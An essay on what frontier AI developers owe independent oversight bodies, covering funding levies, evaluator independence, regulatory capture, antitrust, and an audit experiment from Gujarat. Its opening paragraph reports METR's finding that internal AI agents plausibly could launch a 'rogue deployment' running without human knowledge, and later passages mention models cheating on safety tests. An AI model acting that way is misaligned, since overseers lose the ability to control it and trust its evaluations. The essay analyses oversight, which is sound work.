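Deeper access is a greater burden on developers because it exposes more secrets. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. Outsiders could not have learned this from the models on sale.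 Since all four companies provided this access despite competing fiercely, it is difficult to argue that any of them could not bear the burden.

Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, but an evaluator that held the weights of an unreleased model would have much more to lose. A developer can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on its own computers, as Anthropic does with METR. It may also refuse access to an evaluator with careless security, although a developer that cared about oversight would offer to help fix the problem.

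By far the largest potential cost is losing customers. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn of 2026, in large part because people were unimpressed with GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times. By the end of November, its annualised revenue was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook, a gap of roughly $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. No inspection caused this, but a developer that released a good model several months after its rivals might suffer in much the same way. Anthropic is also vulnerable, because two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 and many of its largest clients have no long-term contract, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports. In one bad month, either company could lose many times what METR raised in half a year.

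Testing doesn't have to cause such delays, because evaluators who are already inside a company can work while it trains the model. Some help also costs a developer almost nothing.

Legal protection for outside researchers is a good example of support that may cost a developer little. A company's terms of service may forbid customers to probe a model's safeguards, so a researcher who does this could lose their account or face a lawsuit. The developer can promise not to ban or sue people who test its models in good faith and report dangerous faults privately before publishing them. It has to define good faith carefully, since a criminal could pose as a researcher, and it needs staff to read the reports. Even so, this might take a few lawyers and engineers rather than a change of business strategy.

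Political support can also require little of a developer. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about independent organisations that would verify AI companies' safety. Anthropic had supported both bills in August. OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, which required even less of it because by then its endorsement could hardly affect the outcome. Developers can also spend far more on politics. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given a total of $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is nearly three times what METR received from all its donors in 2024.

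Cost is therefore a weak excuse for refusing the cheaper kinds of support, but a stronger one when support means delay or when requests for help never stop.

### Shue's argument for respite

Suppose the developer says yes to the organisation that wrote to it, and 39 more write the following week. Each of the 40 asks for 0.1 per cent of the developer's revenue and has a good plan for making AI safer. If the developer considers each request on its own, as Singer's principle seems to require, it might accept them all, because 0.1 per cent is always a small price for preventing a disaster. It would then have given away 4 per cent of its revenue, and it would have the same reason to accept the next request.

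Shue saw that a duty to aid could become endless in this way. The online summary *Shue, Henry. "Mediating Duties"* reports that he thought an individual's duties could not keep growing merely because the number of strangers in need grew. Institutions were part of his solution because they help people more efficiently and also protect those who do the helping, who have their own lives to live and are entitled to some respite. If an institution looks after everyone who needs help, a person can contribute a share and then stop worrying about each new case.

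For this reason, a duty to institutionalise can be easier to bear than a duty to aid. If the developer paid 1 per cent of its revenue into a common fund, it could forward all 40 letters to the fund and get on with its work. Lichtenberg similarly argues in *Oughts and Cans* that acting together reduces the demands on each person, because everyone shares the sacrifice. Even Singer's principle becomes less demanding when many people give, since less remains to be done.

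It is not obvious that a company deserves respite, though. Shue's argument is persuasive because people get tired and have families, friendships and projects of their own, but a company doesn't need rest. If Collins is right that the obligations of collective agents are never too demanding, a company cannot claim respite on the ground that too much is demanded of it.

Part of the argument still applies, because people work for the company and depend on it. If 40 evaluators each send a different questionnaire, the same few safety engineers will have to answer them all, perhaps instead of fixing a model. One common questionnaire would spare them most of this work. A company also has to pay wages, repay loans and deliver what it has promised to customers, which is easier if it knows at the start of each year what oversight will cost. So a company can reasonably want a predictable bill from an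 institution, which is less than the respite Shue had in mind but still useful.

The advantage depends on the institution working. If the fund needs 1 per cent of everyone's revenue and the developers agree on 0.01 per cent, paying that doesn't entitle them to ignore the letters. Developers would like a low limit, so the calculation should start with what adequate testing would cost and then divide that cost among the developers.

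Building the institution can also be harder than giving aid, at least at first. Executives have to spend months negotiating with rivals and officials, and evaluators still need help in the meantime. A developer that wants a lighter burden later may have to do both for a while.

### Dividing a levy

CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying that long-term funding for evaluation should come from "pooled or government sources". A pool would also suit METR, which doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Whether evaluators should take developers' money in any form is a separate question. If developers do pay into a pool, somebody has to decide how much each owes.

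Suppose three firms, A, B and C, must together raise 100 for a testing fund. They earn 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the industry's revenue. A and B each use 40 per cent of the computing power for training models, and C uses 20 per cent.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Fund if C refuses and nobody covers its share | What A and B pay to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By revenue | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 66.7 and 33.3 |
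| By training compute | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 50 and 50 |

The revenue rule follows the ability-to-pay principle that those who have more should contribute more. It is simple, but revenue can be a poor guide to what a young AI company can afford. In 2024, Anthropic's revenue was $386 million and OpenAI's was $3.7 billion, so OpenAI would have paid almost ten times as much, although both were training frontier models with investors' money. By late 2026, Anthropic would have paid more than OpenAI.

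The compute rule is based on the principle that those who contribute more to a risk should pay more to control it. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. A small model trained on data about viruses might be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements, and a careful company would pay the same as a reckless one that used as much compute.

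A would prefer the compute rule and C the revenue rule, but neither preference is evidence about which rule is fairer. Combining the two rules might be better than using either alone.

If C refuses to pay, the fund is 10 short under the revenue rule, and A and B have to decide whether to make up the difference.

On the legal philosopher Liam Murphy's view, A and B would not have to cover C's share. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy argues that the real problem with principles like Singer's is that they demand too much of people who do their part when others don't, not that they demand too much in general. He treats helping others as a shared project in which each of us owes only what we would owe if everyone complied. A therefore owes 60 and B owes 30. C still owes 10, but if it won't pay, the fund has to manage with 90.

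Singer had already rejected this way of thinking. On his view, a donor in Britain would owe only £5 if everyone else who could afford it gave £5, because the refugees would then have enough. When others don't give, giving more than £5 will prevent more suffering. A and B should likewise cover the missing 10, and if they do so in proportion to their revenue, they will pay 66.7 and 33.3 in total.

In the strongest case against Murphy, two children are drowning as two people, Jane and John, walk past. Each should save one child, but John refuses. Horton explains in *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011) that Murphy accepts that Jane is then not required to save the second child, even if she could do it easily. Almost everyone finds this hard to believe. The blog post *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) adds that if Jane should not have to suffer for John's failure, neither should the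 child, who has much more to lose.

Horton still thinks fairness matters. Murphy had doubted that it was strictly unfair to ask everyone who complies to do more, because they all face the same requirement. Horton answers with a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month of extra work, and then demands a second month. The warden would be treating the prisoners unfairly even if he did the same to all of them. But Horton thinks the objection to an unfair burden is stronger when the burden is heavier. Jane has to save the second child because doing so is only a small burden, but she might not have to if she would lose both legs.

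This view also seems the most sensible one for the levy. If A and B covered C's share under the revenue rule, their bills would rise by about 11 per cent. That is a small price if the missing 10 would pay for testing a dangerous model. If B refused too, A would have to pay 100 instead of 60 and would have a much more serious complaint.

The complaint is also stronger under the compute rule, where covering for C would raise A's and B's bills by 25 per cent. If the levy is meant to charge each firm for the risk it creates, A and B would also be paying for a danger that C creates and profits from. Under the revenue rule, they can at least afford the extra charge.

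The effect of C's refusal also depends on what the remaining 90 can buy. If 100 pays for testing ten models, then 90 pays for nine, and on Murphy's view one model goes untested. But if the fund needs a secure laboratory that costs exactly 100, 90 buys nothing. Valentini argues that people may withhold even their fair share when others' refusal makes it foreseeably pointless. If A and B owe no more than their shares, they may therefore keep their money, and the whole 100 is lost because C refused to pay 10. That would be absurd when A and B are rich and could save the laboratory by paying 11 per cent more.

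Valentini thinks justice never requires anyone to do more than their fair share unless a contract or a role requires it, although beneficence might. The firms could create such a contract by agreeing in the levy's rules to cover any member that fails to pay. If C then failed to pay, the others would have to cover its share because they had promised to.

None of this excuses C. *Objectionable Obligations*, a paper on duties that arise from other people's wrongdoing, considers whether someone can be bound by an obligation and still have a moral complaint about it. That describes A and B fairly well, since they should pay but C has wronged them by making it necessary. They could record the extra 10 as a debt, deny C a vote on how the fund spends its money, and ask legislators for a law that would make C pay. If they simply covered the shortfall every year, C would learn that it can refuse and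 lose nothing, and B might wonder why it was paying. But the fund should not retaliate by leaving C's models untested, because the public would bear the risk.

### Does competition excuse a developer?

Developers often say that they would do more for safety if their rivals did too. Anthropic's prospectus contains a version of this claim. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic regarded everything in Amodei's plan except embedded evaluators as useless unless the whole industry joined in. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. At the end of November, it nevertheless delayed training its next model without a matching promise from anyone. So competition seems to limit what a developer will do alone without preventing it entirely.

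Competition is a dangerous excuse. If each developer may skip outside testing because the others do, then all of them may skip it without doing anything wrong. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Lichtenberg quotes in *Oughts and Cans*, objected to the idea that "bad behaviour, if sufficiently common, is self-excusing".

But the loss can be real. Suppose a month of outside testing costs a developer 2 units in postponed sales, and another 15 if its rivals don't wait, because customers leave. Waiting alone then costs 17, and a developer could plausibly say that this is more than a duty to help can require, especially if the customers go to a less careful company.

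If a binding rule makes every developer wait, the loss of 15 disappears and only the loss of 2 remains. Lichtenberg notes that people can easily live with less when their neighbours have less too, and this is even truer of market share, which is entirely relative. A developer can therefore cite the 15 as an excuse for not waiting alone, but not for opposing the rule. If it complains about losing 15, it ought to welcome a law that would prevent that loss. If it lobbies against the law, either it objects to losing even 2, or it hopes to take customers from developers that wait.

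A developer might reply that no rule covers everyone. If a Chinese company or a start-up outside the rule would take a fifth of the departing customers, waiting would cost 5 instead of 2. That is a reason to draft the rule broadly and perhaps to shorten the waiting period. It would justify opposing the rule altogether only if the remaining loss were too great.

Competition is also irrelevant to much of what developers could do to support oversight. A company is unlikely to lose customers because it promised not to sue honest researchers or gave METR truthful answers. Competition also doesn't excuse releasing a model that exposes people to undue risk, since a company isn't entitled to customers it can keep only by endangering others.

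Where competition excuses a developer from acting alone, the developer can still promise support on the condition that its competitors join. A could promise to pay 60 into the testing fund once B and C sign up, and to wait a month before each release once they do the same. If they refuse, A does not have to pay or wait.

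## Should companies build and fund the bodies that oversee them?

A developer that could easily afford to fund oversight may still have a good reason not to. An evaluator that depends on a developer's funding may hesitate to criticise it, and a standards body that developers design may write standards they already meet. If so, a young oversight organisation would do better without a developer's money, and the developer's duty would be to leave such organisations alone or to support only public bodies such as CAISI.

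This objection combines worries about legitimacy and capture. Nobody elected AI companies to decide which risks the public should run, so perhaps they shouldn't make the rules even if they would make good ones. Capture makes the rules worse. Either problem can occur without the other. Three companies could write an excellent testing standard that they have no right to impose, and lobbyists could draft a useless one that an elected legislature then passes.

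### Do companies have any right to govern?

The best-known defence of companies that take on public tasks is called political CSR (corporate social responsibility). In *The new political role of business in a globalized world*, Scherer and Palazzo (2011) argue that globalisation has undermined the division of labour commonly assumed in economics and management, in which companies pursue profit and states provide public goods. They argue that many companies have started to fill the gaps that states leave.

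*Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility* (Scherer, Rasche and colleagues, 2016) defines political CSR as responsible business activity that provides public goods when public authorities can't or won't. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be excluded from its benefits. Protection from an engineered pandemic has both features. If a developer pays for a test that prevents such a pandemic, it also protects people who paid nothing, including its rivals' customers.

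Because the definition covers unwilling governments as well as weak ones, it could apply to the United States. Scherer and colleagues also mention authorities that deliberately hand tasks to private companies, which is roughly what the White House did when it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards. They distinguish such work from lobbying for a company's own advantage. But the distinction depends partly on motive, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company drafting a testing standard wants safety, a head start on its rivals, or both.

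Supporters of political CSR think that when companies govern, they must discuss their decisions openly with the people affected and respond to their reasons. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, comes close to this ideal. It divides votes equally among environmental groups, social groups and businesses. An AI standards body could similarly divide votes among developers, safety researchers and groups that speak for the public.

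Hussain and Moriarty (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, reply that this gives companies the wrong role. They distinguish "supervising authorities" from the "functionaries" those authorities hold to account. They argue that companies ought to be functionaries, but that a vote on the rules makes them supervisors. They would therefore give companies no weight in making policy.

Hussain and Moriarty would leave policymaking to organisations that represent people's political views, such as some campaign groups, rather than to companies. A company competes in a market, which puts it under constant pressure to argue for policies that raise its profits instead of policies that serve the common good. Their objection is to this pressure rather than to companies' power, which a fairer voting system might correct. Giving seats to other groups doesn't relieve the pressure. Nor can a company claim to represent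 its staff politically. People join a company mainly to do a job, just as they join a basketball team mainly to play basketball, so their choice of employer is little evidence of their political views. Hussain and Moriarty concede that some legitimate interests have no organisation to represent them. This is a real difficulty for AI, because the victims of a future catastrophe don't yet know who they are.

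Smith (2018), in *Navigating Our Way Between Market and State*, finds a tension within political CSR. Its supporters borrow from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described the market as a sphere in which people pursue their own interests without having to agree on values. Executives who work under those conditions are poorly placed to host an impartial discussion of right and wrong. Smith also asks what would entitle companies to do a state's work. If the only answer is that nobody else can do it, an AI developer's claim to set standards would lapse once a government agency could do the job. Smith prefers to see markets as places where society delegates tasks that the state might otherwise perform, in which case a legislature could presumably take those tasks back.

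Hussain and Moriarty argue persuasively against giving companies votes in the bodies that oversee them, but their argument doesn't rule out most kinds of support. Taxpayers fund courts without choosing the judges, and witnesses give evidence without joining the jury. Similarly, a developer can pay a standards body, open its models to it and explain which tests are easy to cheat, while leaving the decision to people with no stake in it.

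AI companies have nominally accepted something like this. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III launched ten "Dumfries House Principles" for AI at Buckingham Palace. The Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that company representatives took part in the confidential discussions that produced them. One of the ten is that "technical power confers no right to govern", according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). However, none of the companies formally signed the principles, which have no means of enforcement.

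### Advising, certifying and blocking

How far developers may take part in running an oversight body depends on what the body can do to others.

A body that only advises has no authority over anyone, so developers can sit on it as long as everyone knows who they are and whom they work for. The main danger is that the public will mistake its advice for supervision.

Even when certification is voluntary, it can give the certifier power over companies, because hospitals, insurers and courts could treat the lack of a certificate as a sign of carelessness. If employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set the standard, they would influence whether buyers considered a smaller rival's model safe. Developers should tell a certifier what they know, in public where possible, but they shouldn't vote on the standard or on who meets it. If a law attaches benefits to the certificate, a public authority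 should supervise the certifier, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

A developer can sign a contract that lets an outside panel block the release of its models, much as Meta agreed to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. But no private body has the right to stop a company that hasn't agreed to this, however good the body's judgement, and a company's rivals should have no part in the decision. Only a legislature can grant that power, and the company should be able to appeal to a court. The objection is therefore largely correct for binding rules on the whole industry, and developers should support a public authority, give it evidence and obey it.

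### Influence without bribery

Companies can still gain influence over the legitimate bodies that oversee them. The policy analyst Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this kind of capture can happen without corruption. It often grows out of ordinary contact between regulators and companies, especially in technical fields where the companies know more. An official who wonders whether a model could cheat on a safety test will probably ask the engineers who built it, because few other people could answer.

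Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Asked how the industry influenced policy, 15 mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics, 9 managing information, 7 the media, and 7 officials' deference to high-status companies. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The interviews record expert opinion and don't measure the companies' actual influence. Still, a developer that sincerely wants to help should be troubled by these answers, because a grant to a university laboratory is also a way of influencing academics.

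Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that safety work can itself hold off regulation, because evaluations and alignment techniques can steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A developer could pay for excellent tests, report the results accurately, and then tell legislators that the tests make a law unnecessary. A good test protects people whatever the motives of the company that paid for it, as long as it doesn't displace something better. A developer that funds voluntary oversight should therefore not use it as an argument against compulsory oversight.

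There is limited evidence that the industry overwhelms regulators with technical material, at least in formal consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American consultations about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

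The study doesn't cover private meetings, research grants or jobs, and it counts citations without measuring whether any comment changed a rule. Tran and colleagues review other research suggesting that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also repeat political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule isn't captured merely because it matches what one group wanted. If SAFA adopted a test that Google had proposed, we would still need to know whether the test was good.

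### Ferguson's warning

On 11 September 2026, Amodei called for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that rivals could discuss safety and agree to slow down. Four days later, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of America's two antitrust authorities, criticised this kind of proposal. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion.

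A costly rule can keep new companies out of a market, and an antitrust exemption can let existing companies stop competing with one another. Either might be harmless alone, because existing companies would still face competition from each other or from newcomers. With both, a few companies could stop competing without the threat of losing customers to newcomers. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

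Much of the cooperation that oversight needs may not require an antitrust waiver. Chris Lehane of OpenAI saw no need for one when his company, Anthropic and Google discussed safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials largely agree. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and the division's current head offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, rather than information about prices, customers or output.

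That statement doesn't settle whether developers may agree on when to release models or how fast to improve them. Even if the motive is safety, such an agreement limits what customers can buy, as a cartel does. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

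Ferguson's warning is therefore a good reason for developers to keep plans for shared testing separate from plans to slow down. They can share dangerous findings and testing methods while each decides for itself when to release a model. A law could impose the waiting period that Amodei wants without any agreement among competitors.

### Small companies and open models

The simplest way for a safety rule to protect large companies is to impose a fixed cost. Suppose an audit costs every developer $5 million. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $10 million.

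One reply is to exempt small companies. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for AI legislation that would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. For a developer at the revenue threshold, the $5 million audit would cost 1 per cent of its AI revenue. Such a rule would burden Anthropic and spare most start-ups, so it would be a poor way to protect Anthropic from new competitors.

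But size is an imperfect guide to danger. Anthropic thinks the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense. Such a threshold would cover small companies with dangerous models. A common fund could pay for their audits, so that the rule would remove dangerous models without driving out companies that can't afford an audit.

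Standards are harder to set for open models because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it usually can't monitor how people use the model, and people can remove its safeguards. A standard that required every developer to monitor its users would in effect ban open models. A ban might sometimes be right, but developers of closed models would gain from it, so they shouldn't be the ones to decide. A fairer standard would state how much risk is acceptable and let each developer show how it stays within that limit. Some open models would still fail, but their developers could then dispute the limit or the evidence rather than a required method that doesn't suit open models.

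### Ball's case for private overseers

Ball's paper is the most careful defence of a private system. Ball also challenges the assumption that developers can avoid capture by supporting only public bodies.

Ball expects AI to threaten the income of many powerful groups, including lawyers, doctors, universities and the media. A single government regulator would give them all one place to lobby for restrictions on a technology that competes with them. Agencies are also slow to adopt new tools, and legislatures often underfund them. Ball gives the example of the office that enforces American export controls on AI chips, which lacks the money to enforce them properly despite bipartisan support. Companies might also hesitate to share secrets with an agency that could use them in a prosecution.

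In place of a single regulator, Ball proposes a market in oversight:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses several private bodies, which must show technical competence and independence from the industry.
2. Developers may choose one of these bodies, which sets standards and audits them every year.
3. A developer that meets the standards gets protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models.
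4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards or behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

Developers may choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when a body loses its licence, every developer it certified loses protection. A disaster caused by one company's badly supervised model could then leave the others unprotected, so each has a reason to avoid a lax overseer. To keep the bodies independent, Ball suggests that staff sell their shares in AI companies, that people who recently worked in the industry stay off the boards, and that the law limit the proportion of staff with industry experience.

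The proposal has three strengths. Several bodies could try different methods, which reduces the risk that they all make the same mistake. Open models could have a specialised overseer. The commission gives the system the public authority that SAFA lacks.

However, the threat to revoke licences may be too weak. Suppose a lenient overseer saves a developer 10 a year, and losing protection would cost it 100. If the chance of revocation is 5 per cent a year, the expected loss is only 5 a year, so the developer will choose the lenient overseer. Revocation would probably follow a disaster, and the commission might hesitate to punish a dozen companies for the failure of one. Protection from lawsuits also weakens an incentive that works fairly well for harms of ordinary size. As a compromise, Ball proposes limiting the protection to harms below a certain limit. Anthropic rejects the bargain in its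 framework, saying that compliance with federal rules should not by itself shield a company from liability.

Another weakness is that developers would choose their own overseers. Companies usually choose their own auditors too, and there is unusually good evidence about how this can go wrong.

### The auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court-ordered scheme required the more polluting textile and chemical factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor sent its report to the state's pollution regulator, which could fine or close the factory.

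Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They describe the two-year experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. One group kept the old system. In the other, they changed the auditors' position in several ways:

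- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not pick a friendly one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not withhold the money.
- Independent engineers visited a random sample of factories soon after the auditors and repeated their measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

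Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. According to independent measurements, 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that some were invented.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report wrongly that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful about factories in the new system, so differences in the auditors' honesty can't fully explain the result. An auditor with ten paying clients, six of which break the law, risks more than half its income by telling the truth. If a pool pays the same fee whatever the auditor reports, the auditor loses no income by telling the truth, and back-checks make lying risky.

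Factories in the new system also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts, since they had the most to fear from the regulator once it received honest reports. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the trial which one mattered most. AI evaluation also differs from measuring smoke, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would help a novice make a virus. Still, one evaluator could repeat some of another's tests and check whether the other reported the results accurately. A bigger difference is that honest reports changed what the factories did because a regulator could act on them, and most American AI developers face no such regulator.

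### What METR's refusal of payment can achieve

METR refused payment for its review of OpenAI. This protected it from one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors, since OpenAI could not threaten to withhold a fee. The refusal also makes METR's more reassuring findings easier to believe.

But companies still choose their evaluators, even when those evaluators refuse their money. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to give METR access, and either could choose a different evaluator next time. An evaluator that takes no fee may still fear losing the access it needs to do its work. METR's policy also doesn't provide a second team to repeat its measurements. And it depends on philanthropists willing to pay, so it can't easily support the dozens of evaluators that a full system of oversight would need.

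Anthropic's framework addresses more of these problems. One is the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for whoever will ask the least of them. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and highly rated ones could then be randomly assigned to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. The money could come from the government or a common industry fund. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding, shareholdings and conflicts of interest, and might have to wait before taking jobs with developers.

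Assigning evaluators by lottery makes it much harder for a developer to shop for a lenient one. Suppose two of ten qualified evaluators are lenient. A developer that is free to choose can always hire one of those two. If an agency draws one evaluator at random, the chance of a lenient one is 20 per cent, and if it draws two, the chance that both are lenient is about 2 per cent. But there may not be ten qualified evaluators for each kind of AI danger. With only two, a lottery offers little protection, and assigning a specialist in cyberattacks to judge a biological risk would be worse than letting the developer choose.

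The framework would also require developers to show evaluators unredacted risk reports and their most capable models, and to answer reasonable questions. Evaluators would publish a review, stating whether they disagree with the developer's conclusions. The developer generally could not restrict what evaluators wrote, except to protect confidential information. Under one of Anthropic's enforcement options, an agency could act against a company whose evaluator had too little time, access or independence.

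These are good proposals, and it counts in Anthropic's favour that they would constrain it. But several are only suggestions of what governments "could" do, and Anthropic has not always waited for a law. It picked METR itself, for example, and nothing prevents it from asking a foundation or a university to choose its next evaluator.

### When money does not buy control

The evidence from Gujarat suggests that any kind of support is probably safe if the developer couldn't take anything important away from an evaluator that had just written a damaging report. Five conditions follow from this.

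The evaluator should get its income from a fund with many contributors, whose payments don't depend on its findings. Pooling works less well with few contributors. A company that leaves in anger takes 5 per cent of the budget with it if 20 companies pay equal shares, but a third if only three do. Frontier AI has few developers, so they should commit to funding the evaluator for several years, or the law should require them to pay.

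Someone other than the developer should choose who evaluates it. Otherwise, an evaluator that is paid regardless of its findings can still lose future work over an unfavorable report.

Oversight bodies should be free to publish their findings. A developer may have trade secrets and dangerous details removed, but it shouldn't be able to suppress an unwelcome conclusion. A third party should settle disputes about what to remove.

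An oversight body should have a guaranteed right to examine a developer's models for a fixed period, even after it issues a critical report. This condition is the hardest to meet without a law, because a developer controls its own computers.

Developers may suggest people to run the body, but they should not be able to block an appointment or dismiss a director. A director who owes the job to the companies may favor them without being told to.

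Meeting all five would make an evaluator independent but not necessarily competent, so somebody should also repeat a sample of its work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Public bodies need much the same protection. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration when they apply for approval of a new medicine. A company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient agency. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the industry negotiates the terms with the agency, which critics say gives it a chance to influence the agency. CAISI could face the same pressure if developers paid for it, so supporting only public bodies would not fully remove the risk of capture.

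SAFA's reported plans leave most of the conditions open:

| Condition | What it prevents | SAFA's reported plans |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled money | Cutting off a critic's income | They do not say who would pay |
| Assignment by others | Choosing a lenient evaluator | SAFA would accredit auditors, but might leave developers to choose among them |
| Freedom to publish | Burying a bad report | SAFA would write rules for reporting incidents, but evaluators' rights to publish remain unclear |
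| Guaranteed access | Shutting out a critic | SAFA would support tests before release, but no law would compel a developer to allow them |
| No veto over appointments | Removing a strict director | The founding companies are looking for the first leaders themselves |

The search for leaders gives the most cause for concern, because the founders would be choosing the people who oversee them. According to Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026), the three companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, about becoming chief executive. They also considered Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were possible chairs. None of these people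 would necessarily favour the founders.

Two possible scientific advisers have more specific conflicts. Elizabeth Barnes runs METR, which might need SAFA's accreditation, and Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The field has so few experts that a rule against every connection would exclude many of the best candidates. Advisers with conflicts could still give advice but stay out of decisions about their own organisations.

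The founders could fix much of this before SAFA starts work, without an act of Congress or an antitrust exemption. The board of FINRA, their model, has more public representatives than industry ones. SAFA's founders could adopt the same rule, give the first directors fixed terms, and let an independent committee choose their successors. They could also sign a contract to fund SAFA for five years whatever it finds, and let it assign auditors at random.

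If they refuse, other developers would have a reason to withhold their money from SAFA, but not to refuse evaluators access or honest answers.

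## What do individual researchers and employees owe?

A company can answer an evaluator's questions only through its employees. If OpenAI owes METR a truthful account of a test, an OpenAI engineer has to report the results accurately. It matters whether that engineer has a moral duty to do so, because the company might prefer a less truthful account.

A company's duties fall differently on different employees, who each seem to have a duty to do their part of what the company owes, as far as their position allows. If a developer ought to give evaluators 0.1 per cent of its revenue, its finance director has to make sure the payment goes out. Its receptionist does not owe them 0.1 per cent of a salary, and may only have to let them into the building.

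If a company refuses to meet its duty, its employees don't inherit all of it, because most of them couldn't carry it out. For example, no engineer can lawfully hand over an unreleased model that management has decided to withhold. But employees also have duties that don't depend on their job. Everybody has a duty not to help deceive people about a danger, and on Rawls's view everybody should help to further just institutions when the burden isn't too great.

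### Executives, staff researchers and academics

When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI employees disagreed about how much it should see. Mia Glaese, a vice-president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a researcher, worried that METR would not get enough access and said so internally. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

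Senior executives can settle such a dispute, or at least take it to the people who can. By Young's criteria, that power gives them more responsibility. They also tend to be rich, so losing a job would hurt them less than it would hurt most of their staff. They may know less than their staff about what a model did in a recent test, but they can ask for the results.

A staff researcher may notice that a model behaves oddly weeks before anyone outside the company could, but often cannot delay its release. The personal risk is also high, since a researcher who is dismissed can lose their salary, shares and perhaps the right to stay in the country.

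A professor with a permanent post can criticise a developer without losing the job, but usually can't see unreleased models or internal reports. An academic who depends on a developer for grants or computing power has more to lose by criticising it. Academics can mainly offer expertise, for example by designing tests or pointing out flaws in an evaluator's methods.

### Should institutions come first?

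Asking what individuals owe may be the wrong place to start. Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025), in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, observe that companies, governments and campaign groups have adopted a great many voluntary ethical codes for AI, apparently without improving how AI organisations behave. They argue that AI ethics should prioritise designing institutions over teaching principles to individual practitioners. They think this approach requires legally binding rules, which give organisations a motive to change and help settle what vague principles mean.

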